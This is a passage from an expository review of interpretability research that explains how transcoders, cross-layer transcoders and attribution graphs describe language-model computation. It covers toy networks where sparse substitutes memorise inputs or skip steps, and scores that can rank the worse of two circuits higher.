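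Rare latents may be especially hard to rely on. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether latents in TopK SAEs on GPT-2 stayed active when a text was paraphrased. In the widest SAE, common latents stayed active about 96% of the time, but rare ones only 59%. Allowing more latents to be active at once improved the reconstruction but made the rare ones less stable, because many of them barely ranked among the top activations. Some rare latents may respond to specific wording, so they should switch off in a paraphrase. For the others, an ablation result from one set of sentences may not hold for different sentences with the same meaning.

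To claim that a network uses the features in a whole dictionary, researchers would need to draw latents at random, predict each one's effect from its label, and report how many predictions were correct. The closest results so far are scores for randomly drawn latents with their published labels, which were low.

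## Networks whose algorithm is known

Showing that a latent has the effect its label predicts leaves most of the computation unexplained. The mechanism claim covers every step from input to output. Accurate predictions can't show whether it is true, because two algorithms can give the same output for every input, as different sorting programs do. The most direct way to test the claim is to use a network whose algorithm researchers already know.

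### Transcoders and replacement models

SAEs are awkward tools for describing connections. An SAE decomposes the activations at one point in a network but does not describe the computation that produced them. A latent before an MLP layer influences a latent after it through thousands of neurons, and the strength of that influence depends on what else is active.

A transcoder replaces a layer's computation. It has the same form as an SAE and the same pressure towards sparsity, but it learns to predict the layer's output from the layer's input. Each latent then amounts to a rule that adds a certain vector to the output when a certain pattern is present in the input.

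A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has latents at every layer. Each reads the residual stream at its own layer and has separate decoder vectors for the MLP output of that layer and every later one. One latent can therefore represent a variable that the network reinforces over several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents, while a CLT represented them all at layer 1.

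Substituting transcoders for all of a network's MLP layers produces a replacement model, which researchers can study as a proxy for the original.

### Circuit tracing

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) is the strongest attempt to establish the mechanism claim. It describes cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) trained on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million latents, an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million latents, an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

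With the 10-million-latent CLT, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the research model on 50% of test prompts. The test was demanding because it used only prompts that the research model got right with less than 80% confidence, and because errors in one layer feed into the next. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still gives about 50% for this method. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on prompts from its own tasks, so the two figures are not comparable.

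Because the proxy disagrees with the original model half the time, it is a poor guide to any particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values the original model computed, and add error nodes like those in Marks and colleagues' circuits, so the local model reproduces the original exactly on that prompt.

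Freezing also makes the connections linear, so the input to a latent, before its threshold is applied, is a sum of contributions from the prompt's tokens, earlier latents and error nodes. If two earlier latents contribute 1.0 and −0.3 and an error node contributes 0.4, the total is 1.1, of which the error node's 0.4 is unexplained. The full set of contributions forms an attribution graph, which the researchers prune to the nodes with the most influence on the answer. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

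The unexplained part can be large. On one example prompt, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens, and the rest came from error nodes. With per-layer transcoders, 37% came from the tokens. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes.

#### An addition circuit

The clearest graph describes how Haiku adds 36 and 59. In one path, a latent that responds to a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 promotes sums ending in 5. Another path estimates that the sum is near 92, and together the two paths single out 95.

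The researchers tested predictions from this description in the original model. When they suppressed the latents for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98. The answer was still about the right size, and its last digit was the one that 9 + 9 would give. But when they suppressed the latents for "ends in 9", the model answered 91, although by the same reasoning it should have answered 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. The experiment is better evidence for the two paths than for any exact account of how each one works.

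#### Validation by intervention

Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader check on 20 prompts, deleting latents one at a time and measuring the change in later latents. The influence predicted by the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Some of this agreement probably comes from the design of the test, because the researchers froze attention during these interventions too. They point out that a latent's direct effect on another is then almost certain to match the graph. The informative part of such tests is the indirect effects, where one latent changes a second and the second changes a third.

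In a more demanding test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change to the local replacement model and to the original model, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, and larger dictionaries did slightly worse. They conclude that their descriptions may be accurate only at a very coarse level. In their case studies, they usually changed several latents at once and used the layer where the effect was largest.

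Frozen attention leaves a different kind of gap, because the graph does not explain why the model attends to one word rather than another. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The graph traces the model's prediction of "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it omits the interesting step of how the model located that word. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph does not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct option.

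### A substitute that memorises

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the replacement produces its output in the same way as the original, a property they call mechanistic faithfulness. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) constructed an example, small enough to follow in full, where a transcoder lacks this property.

The network takes the absolute value of each entry in its input, using two neurons per entry:

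yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each entry in the training inputs is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs finds the network's neurons almost exactly. Olah then replaced some of the training inputs, 5% in one run, with copies of a single vector p, which is 1 in its first three entries and 0 elsewhere. The network stayed the same and processes p the same way as any other input. But the transcoder developed a latent that responds to p and outputs all of p at once, while the latents for the first three entries stopped firing on p.

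The problem occurs in a simplified version where every input has three non-negative entries and the network returns it unchanged. A memorising latent has the value ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds it to all three outputs. The latent for the first entry has the value ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), and the latents for the other two follow the same pattern.

| Input | Network's output | Substitute's output | Latents active, faithful version | Latents active, substitute |
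|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |

The substitute handles the repeated input with one active latent instead of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty. It makes errors on inputs like the one in the last row, but if those inputs are rare, the reduction in the penalty outweighs the added error. Olah found that memorising latents appeared when the frequency of p multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty was high enough.

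#### Matching the Jacobian

The two versions agree on p but react differently to small changes around it. If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.1, the network raises only its first output. The substitute raises all three, because they all depend on the memorising latent. The Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output changes with each input, captures this difference. Olah therefore proposed adding a penalty to the training loss:

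‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Here the norm adds up the squared differences between entries. At p, six entries that should be 0 are 1 in the simplified substitute, so the penalty is 6. Computing whole Jacobians would take a lot of computation in a real model, but comparing the two matrices' effects on random vectors gives the same penalty on average. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorising latent, but the latents for single entries remained slightly distorted.

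Olah calls these results very preliminary. A transcoder could satisfy the penalty with latents that have steep slopes but are barely active. In a network with superposition, matching the network's Jacobian exactly may not be desirable. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other features, the Jacobian includes side effects of that sharing, which a good description should leave out.

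### A substitute that skips a step

An ordinary transcoder replaces one layer at a time, which limits how far it can depart from the network. A CLT has more freedom, because its latents can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, tested what it does with this freedom on a network built by hand. The network decides whether

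(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

is true, where each input is +1 or −1 and XOR means that exactly one of the two is +1. Four neurons in the first layer detect the ways in which a can differ from b, or c from d. For example, ReLU(a − b − 1) equals 1 only if a is +1 and b is −1. One neuron in the second layer adds up the four results, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it is active only if both pairs differ.

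The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer latents was ever active. Instead, eight first-layer latents acted as a lookup table. Four of them each responded to one of the four inputs that make the formula true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. The network itself computes the answer from the intermediate results, and cutting the connection between its layers destroys the answer. A researcher reading the transcoder's circuit would conclude that the answer comes straight from the inputs. Per-layer transcoders did find the second step.

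The sparsity penalty again explains the preference for the lookup table. When the formula is true, a description that follows the network needs three active latents, one for each XOR and one for the AND, while the lookup table needs only one. Giving an active latent another decoder vector adds less to the penalty than activating another latent. The usual penalty depends on the length of all of a latent's decoder vectors joined into one, so two vectors of length 1 count as √2, or about 1.41, if they belong to the same latent and as 2 if they belong to separate latents.

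#### Signs of skipping in language models

If cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) skip steps in real models too, their activity should concentrate in early layers. In GPT-2 small, a CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. Per-layer transcoders, trained jointly on the same activations, had similar numbers of active latents in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contributions in CLT graphs came from the first two layers, whereas contributions from per-layer transcoders built up steadily with depth.

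The two tools also produced different explanations of how Gemma continues the MIT software licence, where "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The CLT graph suggested that Gemma relied purely on memorisation. The per-layer graph included latents for lists of present-tense verbs, which combined with latents for forms of "sell". Suppressing the verb latents changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had invented. The verb latents also fired on 11 of 20 new texts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Gemma therefore appears to have a general mechanism that the CLT missed. But nobody knows the true circuit, and the researchers concede that the CLT graph may be correct for this passage.

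When the researchers first presented the work online, one reader asked for inputs on which the CLT and the network give different outputs, such as values between −1 and +1, arguing that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions. The researchers agreed that this would be a useful test but said that faithfulness requires more than matching outputs, since two different methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every pair of numbers. Another reader noted that a single layer could compute the whole formula, so the shortcut might be harmless. The researchers replied that a CLT is supposed to show how the network solves the problem, and this network uses two steps.

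The researchers' preferred remedy is to penalise the decoder vectors for each layer separately, which removes the discount. They had not tried it, but a reader who tried it on Qwen 3 saw little change in how activity was spread across layers. The shortcut may therefore have more than one cause.

### A language model with known parts

A network with only 16 possible inputs can easily learn a lookup table, but language has too many possible inputs for that. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) therefore trained a language model on simple children's stories, designing it so that its parts would be known. The model has five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active on each token keep their values, so the MLP's output is exactly a sum of eight known vectors, one per active neuron. The neurons are also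 easy to interpret, with an auto-interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary model with the same loss.

The researchers trained an SAE to reconstruct the output of the third layer's MLP from that output, and a transcoder to predict it from the MLP's input. Both had the correct number of latents (8,192) and the correct number active at a time (eight). In the main comparison, the transcoder's error was 0.010 and the SAE's was 0.038. The researchers then repeated the test with other settings, using three seeds per setting. They measured similarity as the average best match between the neurons' true output vectors and the decoder directions.

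| Setting | Error, transcoder | Error, SAE | Similarity, transcoder | Similarity, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The transcoder was better every time, but its scores are still modest. Its average similarity of 0.71 is just above the 0.7 threshold that most studies use to match latents between training runs, and the SAE's 0.46 is well below it. For comparison, the closest of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would typically score about 0.24. So an SAE with the right number of latents can explain 96% of the variance in a real language model's MLP output while its directions remain far from the true ones.

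Better reconstruction does not fully account for the transcoder's advantage. The Matryoshka transcoder had a similarity of 0.559 and the first SAE in the table had 0.464, although both had the same reconstruction error, 0.036.

In some respects the SAE had the easier task. It received the vector it had to reproduce, and that vector was a sparse sum of fixed directions, as the method assumes. Korznikov and colleagues infer that imitating a computation constrains the latents more than reconstructing its result does. The encoder may also matter, because each neuron's activity is a simple function of the MLP's input, which a transcoder's encoder can compute. An SAE's encoder has to work out from a sum which eight of 8,192 overlapping vectors were added.

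The comparison may favor transcoders because the MLP has almost the same form. The advantage persisted when the selection rules differed, but an ordinary MLP resembles a transcoder much less. Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary MLP of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one, with an error of 0.078. Each of its neurons mixed roughly 150 of the original neurons, much as superposition would predict. Training a transcoder on this compressed copy and checking whether it finds the original 8,192 neurons would be closer to the problem of interpreting language models.

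#### Formal languages

Researchers can also control what a network has to learn by training it on a formal language, whose rules they know completely. One example is the Dyck languages, which consist of balanced brackets, so "[()]" is valid but "([)]" is not. As *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) explains, a program can recognise them by keeping a stack of open brackets and removing the top one when its matching closing bracket appears. A transformer trained on such strings may not use this method, so researchers can't infer its algorithm from the language's rules.

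Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained SAEs on models of a Dyck language with two types of bracket, a language of expressions, and a simplified English grammar. Interpretable latents often emerged, but the results depended heavily on the training settings. Some latents that tracked a property of the input had no causal effect on the model's computation. Menon and colleagues argue that SAE training should reward causal effects directly, and made a preliminary attempt at this. *Projecting Assumptions* used the same English grammar with two-layer transformers. The parts of speech formed separate clusters in the activations, yet all but one type of SAE had latents that were active together across different parts of speech.

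These results are more relevant to the use claim than to the mechanism claim. They show that a latent can match a variable in a language's known rules without being part of how the network applies those rules.

### Scores that prefer the wrong circuit

Researchers usually judge a proposed circuit by its faithfulness score, which measures how well the circuit reproduces the model's output on its own. In the Sparse Transformer, three neurons alone gave "mirror" 96% of its original probability after "She brushed her hair and looked in the". But deleting them from the full model still left 90% of that original probability. The model has other ways to predict the word, so a circuit can be sufficient without being necessary.

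Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found that the faithfulness score can also rank the worse of two equal-sized circuits above the better one. They used ten small models with known mechanisms and four tasks in pretrained language models where earlier work had identified circuits. They swapped some of each circuit's components for others and compared the resulting versions. The faithfulness score measured how close a circuit's output probabilities were to the full model's. They judged a circuit better if it more often gave the full model's answer on new prompts or, for one task, a correct answer.

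The result depends on what replaces the signals outside the circuit. When the replacements came from other prompts, the score ranked the worse of two altered circuits higher in 0.7–16.3% of pairs in the models with known mechanisms. Most of these errors were small, with a median loss of about half a percentage point in agreement with the full model. Setting the signals to zero gave far worse results. On one task, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 72% of comparisons between the known mechanism and an altered version, and the circuits it wrongly ranked higher matched the full model 61 percentage points less often.

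The same problem affects circuits that automated methods find in pretrained models. With signals from other prompts, the score misranked 13.2–24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. With average values, which Marks and colleagues used for their circuits of SAE latents, it misranked 18.8–46.2%. Geng's circuits consist of ordinary model components, so the rates for circuits of latents may differ.

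Geng and colleagues suspected that the replaced signals put a circuit in conditions that never occur in the full model. To test this, they restored some of the original signals around both circuits in 100 misranked pairs. For 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking on both the search prompts and new ones. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough. The surrounding signals clearly matter, but the search tried up to 50 sets per pair. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show whether those rankings are just as easy to reverse.

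Their standard also measures whether a circuit gives the right answers with part of the model replaced, and two circuits can give the same answers by different mechanisms. So passing it would not establish the claim about mechanism, though failing it is a good reason to reject a circuit.

### From constructed networks to trained ones

Olah's network and the Boolean formula are each enough to refute the general claim that a sparse substitute with a low error must work like the original. We can't use them to estimate how often substitutes go wrong in a large model, because their designers chose the conditions. Some of those conditions occur in practice, since text contains many repeated passages, such as software licences, and transcoder training rewards sparsity. Others may not, because a large model has far too many possible inputs for a complete lookup table, which might force a transcoder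 to learn more of the real steps.

The Jacobian test can be applied to large models without knowing their algorithm. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, used it on a layer of Gemma 3 4B and found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's, so even the best-scaled version would account for about 9% of the MLP Jacobian's squared size. This is weaker evidence against the transcoder than it seems, because keeping only the MLP's own most active neurons gave a similar or better match in late layers, which suggests that any description with few active units would miss much of the Jacobian. Superposition may also blur the Jacobian, as Olah warned.

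Shabalin and Piotrowski identified latents that copy single neurons, meaning that the latent's encoder and decoder both closely resemble the neuron's. Across 13 public transcoders, these copies were a minority of the latents but made up around half of all activity in late layers. In Gemma 3 4B, they accounted for essentially all of the similarity of 0.3, while the other latents together reached about 0.05. The copies were also more reproducible. Two transcoders with 32,000 latents and different seeds shared 9,800 latents, of which 7,600 were copies.

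The evidence for faithfulness is therefore strongest for latents that resemble neurons, which dictionary learning was meant to improve on. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons make a much worse replacement model than transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same at first. They then trained one linear map to correct the output of the most active neurons, and the resulting model matched the original model's predictions more closely than a transcoder did. Its reconstruction error was still higher, so some of what transcoders reconstruct seems to have little effect on the original model's predictions.

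The other latents may still describe something real. In a test with two-word phrases, a transcoder latent chosen for a phrase responded most strongly to that phrase about 76% of the time, while a neuron almost never did. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model represents such phrases as units. Their Jacobian test covers only small changes in the input, so it could miss a latent that matters when the input changes a lot.

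Their early results on CLTs fit the Boolean example. In two public CLTs, the more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. One would expect this if the long-range connections were shortcuts, but also if those latents represented variables that the model spreads over neurons in several layers, which CLTs were designed to find.

The results for arithmetic are more encouraging. Earlier research had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found latents matching these neurons in three public transcoders, and removing their contributions lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Transcoders trained without any information about addition had recovered parts of a mechanism that other researchers found independently.
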